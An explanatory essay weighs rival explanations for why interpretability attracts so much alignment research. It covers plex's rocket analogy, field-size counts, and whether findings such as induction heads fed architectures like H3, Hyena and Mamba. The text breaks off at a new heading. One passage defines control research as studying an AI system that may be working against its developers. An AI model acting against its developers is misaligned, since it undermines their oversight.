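# Why interpretability attracts so much alignment research: capabilities incentives and the rival explanations

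## What is the dispute, and what are the rival explanations?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people in charge of them. Interpretability, one of its branches, tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the network predicts text well. Interpretability is needed because engineers don't choose these numbers, so they can't simply look them up to find out why the model gave a particular answer.

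Much of the debate is about mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify the internal features and computations that cause a model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review with dozens of authors, describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between researchers, defines it in more practical terms as reverse engineering that starts with small parts such as neurons and works up.

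For example, given the words "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, usually completes the year sensibly, with a number above 32. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien partly worked out how. Some components carry the starting year forward to the position where the model predicts the next digits, and later layers then raise the probability of the larger numbers. This is a small result about a small model, but it is definite and other people can check it. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, later used the same task to try a newer method.

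Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people intend. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because someone who understands how a network compares two years may also see how to make it compare them better. Capabilities spillover is an improvement in capabilities that results from research presented as safety work.

Many alignment researchers think interpretability has become one of the largest areas of their field, and they disagree about why. The disagreement is somewhat heated because, if interpretability attracts people and money on the expectation that it will help companies build stronger models, some of those who joined the field to make AI safer may be speeding up the advances they fear.

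### The rocket analogy

The suspicious answer comes from *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, 2024), a short post from October 2024 on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. plex (a forum name) begins with the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives the same share for NASA in 1966. The figure surprised plex until a friend remarked that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. plex then wonders how much keener the Apollo scientists were because they could think of themselves as explorers rather than people preparing to kill millions.

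plex treats interpretability the same way. Its growing dominance had been surprising too, since plex thinks it does little about the deadliest problem, which is very capable systems that pursue goals of their own. Again a friend had an explanation: opening up a network would let companies find new "unhobblings", changes that free a model to use ability it already has.

plex argues that commercial pressure channels idealists into dual-use work, meaning work that serves capabilities as well as safety. In the proposed mechanism, researchers look inside a model and notice that it does something inefficiently. The company fixes the inefficiency, or uses the same tools to judge whether some other change has helped. Because the work is profitable, the company has a reason to support more of it, and idealistic people keep arriving because the job has "safety" in its title. plex offers one technical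 example, a remark by the designers of the Hyena architecture, and otherwise argues from incentives.

plex makes the same charge about "obedience", the methods that get a model to follow instructions, and there the commercial case is much plainer. The post quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who observes that ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so fast had it not been helpful. There is also a social part to the story. People copy those who visibly do well, plex thinks, and interpretability researchers have more wealth, confidence and company than the people who work on the philosophy and mathematics of alignment.

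plex's argument needs two claims that are easy to run together. One is that interpretability can make AI more capable. The other is that this is why the area grew. Plenty of people who love the field accept the possibility of spillover. So8res, another forum writer, praised interpretability research and still warned that there are reasons to keep even this work private, in case its insights push the capabilities frontier. Christopher Olah, who founded much of the field and works on it at Anthropic, has described weighing each release case by case, safety benefit against the risk of acceleration. Both take the side effect seriously without saying that it drew anyone in. The claim that it did, the spillover explanation, needs evidence about what funders expected and what they did because of it.

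One commenter disputed the Apollo half of the analogy, objecting that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are not much use for delivering nuclear weapons. The commenter added that NASA tended to modify military rockets, so much of the technology had passed from the military to NASA. Spending figures support the point about the budget. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, of which $9.4 billion (36%) went on launch vehicles and $8.1 billion (31%) on spacecraft.

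Jackson Wagner replied under plex's post that spacecraft had military uses too, since satellites photograph missile silos, guide weapons and warn of launches. He granted that the human side of Apollo, the spacesuits and life support, turned out to be mostly useless to the military, though nobody could have been sure of that in the 1960s. His reply supports the analogy with NASA as a whole more than the analogy with Apollo, because the command and service module and the lunar module, both built to carry astronauts, account for $6.2 billion of the $8.1 billion.

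plex gave ground. Most of NASA's work probably had no direct application in war, plex agreed, but NASA would not have had anything like as large a budget without the overlap with a critical national security concern. This is a better claim than the one in the post, because it concerns the budget and leaves open what most of the engineers were doing. It has an exact counterpart in AI. Most interpretability projects could be useless for products while the hope of a useful few keeps the whole team in funds.

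Another commenter thought Apollo's main motive was to show neutral countries that the American system was superior, and the documents tend to support this. In April 1961 Kennedy asked whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon. Johnson (1961) replied with a memorandum, *Evaluation of Space Program*, that named leadership as the goal. *The Evolution of the NASA-DoD Relationship from Sputnik to the Lunar Landing*, a doctoral dissertation, describes NASA's crewed programmes as tools that presidents used to win prestige. The Defense Department meanwhile had two crewed projects of its own, Dynasoar and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, which were largely classified and intended for reconnaissance, so the government could pursue military spaceflight without Apollo.

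None of this refutes plex's guess about the budget, since prestige and security were hard to separate in the Cold War, and plex quotes a passage to that effect in a footnote. But it does make Apollo weaker support for plex's argument. The history better fits a different suspicion about AI, that a company might pay for interpretability because it looks good and rely on its capabilities teams for capabilities research.

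The planners who chose the Moon landing also had different aims from the people who paid for it, and both groups got what they wanted. The historian John Logsdon writes that NASA's technical planners settled on a lunar landing in mid-1959, when they had no political guidance and only had to pick the goal that would best serve exploration. Two years later, according to *The NASA Position*, the agency's leaders mostly agreed with the political case and used the opportunity to add weather satellites, scientific probes and a nuclear rocket to the plan.

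### The tractability reply

A commenter on LessWrong argued instead that interpretability is popular because people can make progress on it. A newcomer can take on a well-scoped project, try something and soon learn whether it worked. Most other directions that might help align far more capable systems lack such projects and tight feedback loops, and according to the commenter, working on them is miserable. On this view, people's preference for interpretability can be explained without a hidden commercial motive.

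The same commenter doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, meaning a gain that would have come later or not at all without it. If so, commercial incentives might explain only a small fraction of the area's popularity, and its lack of use for capabilities might even discourage companies from funding it. A manager who wants better models and sees no return from the interpretability team has a reason to hire for another team instead. The commenter thought companies' choices depended a lot on chance, including which directions appeal to the leadership and whether a good researcher happens to be free.

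All this is one person's judgement, given without figures, and plex pushed back on it, asking whether an outsider would know if a training improvement had drawn on interpretability, and whether the lack of use would last as the methods got better. The commenter conceded that interpretability would probably become useful for capabilities in time, but was unsure whether it would be more or less useful than working on capabilities directly, because mechanistic understanding has a poor record as a research strategy, though that could change once the understanding is good enough. Plex's questions are fair because the spillover explanation depends on what companies expect, which may include benefits that have not appeared yet. But an explanation that rests only on expectations is hard to test, and each year without a benefit to capabilities makes the expectation less plausible.

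plex also floated a compromise. Perhaps company leaders favour interpretability because it resembles the machine learning they already know, with no thought of profit. The commenter half agreed: leaders find it far more appealing than strange philosophy and far less appealing than RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings train a model to give answers they like). RLHF is a useful comparison here, since it shows what commercial demand for an alignment method looks like when nobody disputes it.

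Another commenter, who had talked to a fair number of people entering the field, reported that interpretability is easier to understand, has cleaner projects and seems less weird to academics. plex agreed that this was a large part of what was going on and could well be the main cause. By the end of the thread, the two sides were arguing about how much each explanation contributed.

The tractability reply also has a weakness, because quick feedback on whether an experiment worked doesn't show whether it made anything safer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by people who do this research, recommends that projects include a test task that "stops you fooling yourself", which suggests that the ordinary feedback isn't enough. The commenter who proposed the tractability explanation knew this, and often argues that the field suffers from the streetlight effect, searching where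 it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be.

### Six explanations

Spillover and tractability are two of six proposed explanations. Each involves somebody's motive, and each makes at least one prediction that a rival does not.

The **spillover** explanation is that company leaders expect people who understand a model's internals to help them build stronger models and better products. They therefore give interpretability teams jobs and computing power, and researchers go where the jobs are. If this is the main cause, interpretability should get a smaller share of alignment funding from charities and other funders that don't sell AI than from AI companies. The tractability explanation gives no reason to expect that gap, because the problems are equally tidy whoever funds the work.

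The **tractability** explanation is that researchers choose areas where they can finish projects and know whether they succeeded. If so, a well-scoped area with no commercial value should also attract many researchers, and a neglected area should grow soon after someone gives it good tools and a clear test. Someone who believes the spillover explanation would expect neither.

A commenter on plex's post suggested that people choose interpretability for their careers, because it gives them skills and publications that also impress employers who have nothing to do with safety. If so, applications to work on interpretability should rise and fall with hiring and pay for machine learning engineers in general. The job market should matter much less if people chose the work because they thought it was the best way to reduce risk.

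**Founders and training.** Early leaders wanted colleagues, so they wrote tools and courses and took on students, who then took on students of their own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for opening the black box. Suppose a mentoring programme assigns two similar applicants, more or less by accident, to mentors in different areas. If this explanation is right, the two should still be working in different areas years later, but if careers explain more, both should have moved towards work that pays well.

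**Reputation and regulation.** On this explanation, companies fund safety work that outsiders can see and admire because they want to attract staff, reassure the public and prepare for regulation. One commenter, calling it the more cynical hypothesis, described companies' safety spending as a political ploy to draw talent and look responsible to regulators. A company with these motives would publicise its interpretability findings widely, whereas one seeking a technical edge would keep the most useful findings to itself. The policy Olah described makes this test less reliable, because outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory is withholding a result to avoid accelerating AI or to stay ahead.

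**Merit.** Informed people want to reduce the risk from AI, judge that interpretability is the best way to do it, and put their time or money there. Amodei calls working out what models are thinking a task of "overriding importance". If judgements like his drive the area, people should leave when the evidence for its usefulness gets worse, even though the projects are as well scoped as ever. Tractability alone would keep them where they are. (Amodei's words are weak evidence of motive by themselves, since an executive who cared mainly about reputation would write the same sentence.)

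All six explanations can be partly true, even of the same person. Imagine a student who finds a free interpretability course, which exists because an early leader in the field wrote it. She picks a project from the course because it looks doable in a fortnight, enjoys it, and comes to believe that the work matters. She then joins a company where one manager thinks her tools might help with debugging and another likes having something to show to regulators. She might have chosen a different area without the course, or left without the job. Each was necessary, so she counts in full towards the effect of each. Estimates of how much smaller interpretability would be without each cause therefore need not add up to 100%.

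### Why people enter, why organisations pay, and what the area deserves

The debate under plex's post keeps shifting between why people enter interpretability, why organisations fund it, and whether it gets more attention than it deserves. Evidence about one of these questions can be almost useless for answering another.

Individual researchers choose what to work on for many personal reasons, which often have little to do with strategy. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) says he wants to know about a model's goals and beliefs, and cares about low-level mechanics only so far as they help with that. This is one person's account of himself, but the reasons he gives are mostly curiosity, with some judgement of the research's merit, and he doesn't mention an employer.

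A few executives and grant-makers decide where the money goes, and their motives may differ from those of the people they pay, as Kennedy's differed from those of NASA's planners. When the career argument came up in the thread, a sceptic of the spillover explanation found it plausible that people go into interpretability to build their skills, but doubted that Anthropic or Google DeepMind pay for the research to train future engineers. The sceptic pointed out that these were quite different arguments. The tractability reply likewise explains why a student would pick interpretability much better than it explains why a company would pay the student's salary for years.

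Whether interpretability gets too much attention is a question of value, which no discovery about researchers' motives can settle. Looking back on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex mostly stood by its main claim, but summed it up as saying that interpretability is "insufficient for saving the world" and has strong potential to boost capabilities. Both could be true even if everyone had entered the area for good reasons. The commenter who put forward the tractability explanation rejected plex's account of the cause but still thought more people should take on the ill-defined problems. One comment under *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* calls interpretability the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning, but adds that people are probably overweighting it.

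That combination makes sense because how much support an area deserves depends on what the next researcher or dollar would add. Even the best area can be overcrowded, and a weak one can deserve a subsidy while it is young. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* compares such a subsidy to industrial policy. Some defenders of interpretability add that researchers can't move freely between topics. Someone with a background in machine learning may do good interpretability work but have little to offer on the philosophical side of alignment. If so, were a hundred people to leave interpretability, fewer than a hundred would move to the neglected problems, and some would build AI instead.

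## Is interpretability really the most popular area of alignment research?

All six explanations assume that interpretability is unusually popular. It is the largest area of alignment research by some counts, and second or fourth by others. The counts differ partly because they measure different things, such as papers, staff or money, and partly because researchers haven't agreed on the boundaries between areas.

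### Conference papers

The best evidence that interpretability is the most popular area comes from the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 one group collected all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019 and used a language model to classify them by title and abstract. The model first sorted every paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then gave each of the 2,328 safety papers (4.2% of the total) one of 17 labels.

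| Area | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other areas | 267 | 11% |

Alignment training includes methods such as RLHF. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them, and red-teamers attack a model to find its failures. Safeguards are the filters and monitors around a model in use. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people struggle to check.

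Sorting errors probably don't explain interpretability's lead over alignment training. The language model would have to have made 100 errors to produce that lead, even if every one put an alignment training paper under interpretability. The ranking depends more on how the categories are drawn. Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards are all about attacking and defending models, and if they counted as one area, it would have 783 papers and come first. Interpretability is itself a broad category, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, divides into 14 research agendas.

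The least certain boundary is with explainable AI, an older field that tries to give people understandable reasons for a model's decisions. The classification puts explainable AI outside safety. A paper on why an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf would probably fall outside the 657, but a paper that used a similar method on a language model and mentioned alignment in its abstract would probably be included. The group admits that this boundary is fuzzy, and it has published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning on every paper. The count could be too low, because some interpretability papers will have been put in the wrong class, or too high, because some authors mention safety only in passing.

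The group could verify a link to a known safety organisation or funder for only about 600 of the 2,328 papers. Even allowing for the tenth or so of affiliations it thinks it missed, most of the papers seem to come from the wider machine learning world. The 28% is therefore a better guide to what machine learning researchers do when they write about safety than to the choices of the smaller community that plex was writing about.

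That smaller community often publishes elsewhere. Conference proceedings leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, which matters a great deal for some areas. Control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of an AI system that may be working against its developers, has nine conference papers in eight years. Arb Research's review, which includes blog posts, lists 22 outputs on control for a single year. Interpretability's share seems to depend much less on the source. The review's 14 interpretability agendas list 202 outputs, roughly a quarter of the review's total of about 800 links. That is close to the conference figure, although some outputs appear under more than one agenda.

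Even the number of safety papers varies with the rule for including them. Corm, in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had a language model pick out the ones that were clearly about safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers. Corm points out that this method favours the topics of the first 350. An earlier study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, had a similar limit. CSET looked for groups of papers that cite one another, but only in robustness, interpretability and reward learning, so the study can't show how interpretability compares with areas outside those three.

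### Papers from the AI companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found a different order at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the three. They collected 80 relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to the category that fitted best. Better ways of using human feedback came first with 31 papers (39%). Mechanistic interpretability was second with 19 (24%), ahead of robustness with 10 and safety evaluations with nine.

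The company and conference counts differ partly because they define their categories differently. The companies' human feedback category includes debate between AI systems and other approaches to scalable oversight, which the conference count separates from alignment training. Together, scalable oversight and alignment training have 621 conference papers, almost as many as interpretability. The companies' interpretability category is also narrower, since it covers only mechanistic interpretability. The two counts therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline percentages, though human feedback still clearly leads at the companies.

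Counting published papers may also overstate interpretability's share of research. Delaney and colleagues observe that mechanistic interpretability is fairly unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness research could teach attackers how to get round a company's defences. Their count leaves out unpublished work and anything a company released in another form, though they tried to allow for this by also assessing each company's incentives. They also counted few enough papers that five more on interpretability would have raised its share by several percentage points.

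The count is out of date. It included no papers on control, but a year later Arb Research listed a control team at Anthropic and control work at Google DeepMind. Of the 14 outputs from 2025 that the reviewers chose for Google DeepMind, five are about reading or altering a model's internals, judging by their titles. One is a report on why the company's interpretability team was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. This is a hand-picked list from one company, so it shows at most that interpretability research was continuing.

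### People

Staff numbers more directly measure what the explanations are about, because a person who chooses interpretability gives up the chance to work on something else. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which counts two half-time researchers as one.

In 2025 a researcher listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work, with 645 full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) in total, and gave each organisation one label. The ten labelled "interpretability" have 122 FTEs, 19% of the total. Only a miscellaneous category is larger, with 220, while evaluations has 100 and language model safety has 87.

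But 40 of the 122 are at Anthropic, which the list puts entirely under interpretability, though interpretability is only one of the 13 safety teams that Arb Research names there. Without Anthropic, interpretability has 82 of the remaining 605 FTEs, or 14%, and drops from second place to fourth, behind evaluations and language model safety.

The one-label rule can also undercount interpretability researchers. The list puts Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs under the miscellaneous heading and OpenAI's 15 under language model safety, though both companies have interpretability teams. Interpretability's share of the 645 would be 13% if nobody at the three companies worked on it and 26% if everybody did. Neither case is realistic, but the true figure for this set of organisations should be between them, not counting interpretability researchers at other organisations under the miscellaneous heading.

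The list has other weaknesses. Its compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. Apart Research, which runs short research projects, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. One critic objected that the list measures how many people work at AI safety organisations and misses academics who do the same research without calling it AI safety, and the compiler agreed. It is hard to say how this affects interpretability's share, because university groups do a lot of interpretability but also a lot of robustness and alignment training.

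Arb Research estimated FTEs for each research agenda, regardless of employer. Its ranges for the 14 interpretability agendas total 384 to 934 FTEs, several times the 122 in the organisation list. The largest agenda is reverse engineering, at 100 to 200.

That total probably counts some people more than once. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" each have an estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs, and the reviewers give the same ten example names for both. One of the ten is Dario Amodei, who also runs a company. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, appears under five of the 14 agendas. The reviewers could have avoided double counting by dividing each person's time between agendas, but this seems unlikely because they say they spent only about two hours on each entry. The heading also includes some work at the edge of interpretability, such as tracing a model's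 behaviour back to particular training examples.

The same review estimates that more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model until its outputs improve, so this area may be larger than interpretability. At most of the large companies, the teams that turn a raw language model into a product do this work. The low ends of the estimates for 11 agendas in evaluations and red-teaming add up to 341 FTEs, compared with 384 for interpretability, and the errors are too large to rank the two.

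Interpretability's rank by staff depends heavily on whether adjusting a commercial chatbot counts as alignment research. If it counts, because the aim is to make a model do what people want, interpretability could reasonably be placed second, but if it's treated as ordinary product development, those 500 people are left out and interpretability comes at or near the top. People who complain that interpretability dominates the field usually seem to take the second view, at least implicitly. That's defensible, but it removes the most commercially useful alignment work from the comparison before anyone has asked whether commercial usefulness makes an area grow.

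### Money

Spending by area is much harder to determine. Arb Research names funders for most agendas but almost never gives amounts. For sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, it lists the funders as "everyone, roughly". The few amounts it gives for specific agendas are for other areas. For example, it lists more than $1 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving for research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on one narrow task starts to misbehave more generally. The review also lists a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that offered $40 million across 21 research areas, but that total doesn't show how much went to interpretability.

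Staff numbers are a poor substitute for spending figures, because a researcher at an AI company probably costs far more than a doctoral student, especially once computing power is included. Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire have 69 of the 122 FTEs in the organisation list, which would tend to make interpretability's share of spending larger than its share of staff. But people who work on iterative alignment are also mostly at large companies, so accounting for cost would raise that area's share too, perhaps by more.

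Paper counts aren't a safe guide to funding either. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a table of 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, funding and research attention rarely align, and one tends to follow the other by years. If that is right, the 657 conference papers may partly reflect what funders wanted some years ago, or they may be an early sign of what funders will support next. Interpretability is also a large part of a small field. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares.

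### A large share, a growing share and an excessive share

Interpretability has a large share of alignment research by any of these counts, though it isn't always first. There is less evidence than one might expect on whether that share is growing.

Interpretability has grown in absolute terms, but so has safety research as a whole. The three conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 999 in 2026, and the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. An area could therefore have grown about tenfold and kept roughly the same share. In 2023, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness, which had been the largest area from 2020 to 2022. But with only 101 papers across 17 areas that year, a handful of papers could have determined the order.

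The totals put interpretability's share of safety papers since 2024 between 21% and 31%, which is compatible with fast growth, slow growth or a slight decline. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 215 date from before 2024. If all of those were about interpretability, the area would have 442 of the 2,113 papers since then, or 21%. If none were, it would have 31%.

The founding dates in the organisation list are more suggestive, and point to a possible boom in 2024, at least among new organisations. All ten interpretability organisations were founded in 2021 or later, six of them in 2024. Those six have 57 of the 83 FTEs at the 15 listed organisations founded that year. None of the five organisations founded in 2025 is labelled as interpretability, but the list dates from September of that year and five is too few to show a trend. The FTE figures are 2025 staff numbers grouped by founding date, so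 they can't show how many people older organisations moved into or out of interpretability.

Whether interpretability's share is excessive depends on how much it ought to have. There is no reason to want an equal split between the 17 conference areas, which would give it 6%. plex complained more specifically that the philosophy and mathematics of alignment get too little by comparison, and the counts agree with one another more closely on that comparison than on anything else. The conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and agency. Part of that gap is due to where theorists publish. But Arb Research, which reads the forums, gives eight theory agendas a total of 14 to 73 FTEs, and the low end of its range for interpretability is at least five times the high end of theirs. The organisation list has 122 FTEs in interpretability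 and 18 in theory. Ten of those 18 were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical work closed in 2024, according to the list.

The imbalance is therefore real, and no plausible change of method would remove it. Whether it is a mistake depends on how much another theorist would achieve compared with another interpretability researcher. Someone who expects theory to make little progress before powerful systems arrive could accept every number here and still think five to one is about right.

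## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

plex explains interpretability's popularity by the help it could give to companies that want stronger models. Outsiders can partly check whether it has given any, because people who design new kinds of model often explain in print where their ideas came from. The published record includes several real cases of influence. But none clearly shows that a leading model is better, or arrived sooner, because of interpretability research.

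### A test with four steps

People who worry about spillover often point to a capabilities paper that cites interpretability research. A citation is weak evidence, since researchers cite work for many reasons and most new designs never reach a product. A convincing case needs four things:

1. **Inspiration.** An interpretability finding led someone to a new method.
2. **Improvement.** The method beat the alternatives in a fair comparison.
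3. **Adoption.** Developers used it in leading models.
4. **Timing.** The method would have come later, or not at all, without the finding.

Timing is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the finding. The most useful evidence is whether other people were reaching the same idea through other methods.

### What induction heads are

The best-documented case begins with the discovery of induction heads at Anthropic. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use components called attention heads to move information between them. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

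This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head, called the induction head, finds the token marked this way and raises the probability of "sat". The same procedure works on random strings of tokens, so the model can't simply have memorised common phrases.

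*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads, a type of attention head, might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better as it sees more of it. The researchers examined 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning suddenly improved at the point in training when induction heads formed, and removing these heads from small models greatly reduced it. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. The researchers gave safety as their motive, partly because in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long text.

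### H3 and Hyena

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a compressed running record of the text, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why state space models did worse than attention at language modeling. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special symbol appears twice in a string of letters, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs of letters and numbers and has to give the number paired with the final letter, so the right answer after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2. Attention solved both tasks, but the existing state space models, S4D and Gated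 State Spaces, did not.

Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens that were far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, with a part for each ability. One state space model holds the last few tokens, another can store a token for the rest of the text, and the layer compares tokens by multiplying the two models' outputs and the input together. The table gives accuracy on the two tasks and perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

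| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not given |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

Interpretability research inspired H3 about as clearly as it has inspired any architecture, and H3 on its own was a large improvement on earlier state space models. But it still fell slightly short of the transformer, and the version that beat the transformer kept two ordinary attention layers. Gated State Spaces had scored barely above chance on the induction task, yet with the same two layers it did almost as well as the H3 version with attention, so adding a little attention removed most of the advantage of the interpretability-inspired layer.

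The mixed version still performed well at larger sizes. At 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), it had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text (lower is better), compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. At 1.3 billion parameters, it generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a transformer. Training at these sizes also depended on FlashConv, a faster way of running the calculations on graphics chips that is unrelated to induction heads.

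Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) went further in *Hyena Hierarchy* and removed attention altogether. They extended the artificial tasks, which they described as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and used them to choose between designs. Their Hyena model roughly matched a 355-million-parameter transformer with about 20% less computation, but it saved almost no computation in a comparison at around 125 million parameters. Hyena became faster than well-optimised attention at a text length somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and was 100 times faster at 64,000 tokens.

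Poli and colleagues also found that designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on real text. This may be the most useful thing capabilities researchers got from induction heads, since they could reject a bad design after training only a tiny model. They have kept using the test, and *Geometric SSM* (2025) includes a harder version in which a sequence of tokens, rather than a single one, signals what the model must recall.

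The most successful descendant is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), which combines parts of the H3 design with a standard transformer component and lets the current token determine what the model keeps in its record and what it drops. Gu and Dao credit intuition from the induction task and a second task, selective copying. With about three billion parameters, Mamba matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times faster than transformers.

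AI21 Labs combined Mamba layers with attention layers in its Jamba models, and Nvidia did the same in Nemotron-H. These are serious commercial models, though not the strongest of their time. The developers of the strongest closed models mostly don't disclose their designs, so H3's influence on those models is unknown.

The case is weakest on timing. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper on neural network memory, years before anyone described induction heads, and say that their layer was loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation of attention that takes less compute. Selective copying also adapts a task from 2016, and Gu and Dao connect their central idea to the gates in older recurrent networks. People working on state space models already knew that their models were bad at language, so they had good reasons to test recall. The discovery of induction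 heads probably brought the diagnosis forward, perhaps by months, but someone would very likely have made it anyway.

### Attention sinks, gates and other examples

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, Potts (2025) says one could make a very long list of improvements that came from interpretability. His short list includes H3 and a 2013 result by Zeiler and Fergus, who worked out which parts of an image a network was responding to and used what they learned to build a state-of-the-art image classifier. Interpretability clearly inspired that improvement, although deeper networks overtook their classifier within about a year.

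Potts also mentions register tokens. Large image models tend to use unimportant patches of a picture, such as bits of sky, to store information about the whole picture. Researchers who noticed this added a few blank tokens to hold that information, and the models improved. Meta later included register tokens in its DINOv3 image model, so this example also meets the adoption condition, but for image models.

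Potts's example of steering is harder to classify. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs in order to change what it does. Potts credits causal abstraction, a method for testing explanations of a network's internal causes, with making steering work better. A company might well pay for that, but steering mainly gives people more control over a model, which needn't make the model more capable.

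Attention sinks are the strongest recent case in language models. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted chatbots to keep running through very long conversations. Discarding the oldest tokens saves memory, but it raised the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, a Meta model, from about 5 to over 5,000. Plots of attention in a smaller Llama-2 model showed that most layers attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. Keeping four line breaks at the start worked almost as well as keeping the original opening.

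Xiao and colleagues argue that attention heads focus on the first token because each head's attention must add up to one. When nothing relevant is available, the attention still has to go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because it is accessible from every later position. They therefore kept the first four tokens along with the recent ones. This allowed models to process four million tokens, up to 22 times faster than the only workable alternative, though the models still couldn't use the discarded text.

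A major developer has used a version of this idea. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give each attention head a learned extra term that lets it attend to nothing, and OpenAI likened the term to attention sinks. Outsiders know about the term because the models have open weights. But OpenAI also likened it to a proposal by Evan Miller, which Xiao and colleagues cite as a possible remedy. They say the proposal came out of research on compressing models, where unusually large internal values cause trouble. Two groups reached much the same idea in the same year, which suggests that either could have done so without the other.

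Gated attention shows how easily interpretability can get too much credit. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, compares more than 30 variants of gated attention, which adds a small component that scales its input up or down. The best variant reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, whereas adding parameters to the model got it no lower than 5.95. That variant also reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and Alibaba later used it in Qwen3-Next.

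Qiu and colleagues started from gates, which have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and from a hint that gating had produced some of the gains credited to other features in earlier designs. Attention sinks came up in their analysis of why the gate helps, so the better model did not result from a finding about sinks. They could have picked the same variant from their results without examining attention at all.

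The answer depends largely on what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analyses based on intuition and trial and error, and by that standard interpretability has contributed to almost every advance in the field. But plex's suspicion is about research that people join for the sake of safety. Xiao and colleagues were trying to make models efficient, which explains their work without a hidden commercial motive. Of the language-model cases here, only induction heads clearly began with research that people join for safety.

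### Interpretability during training

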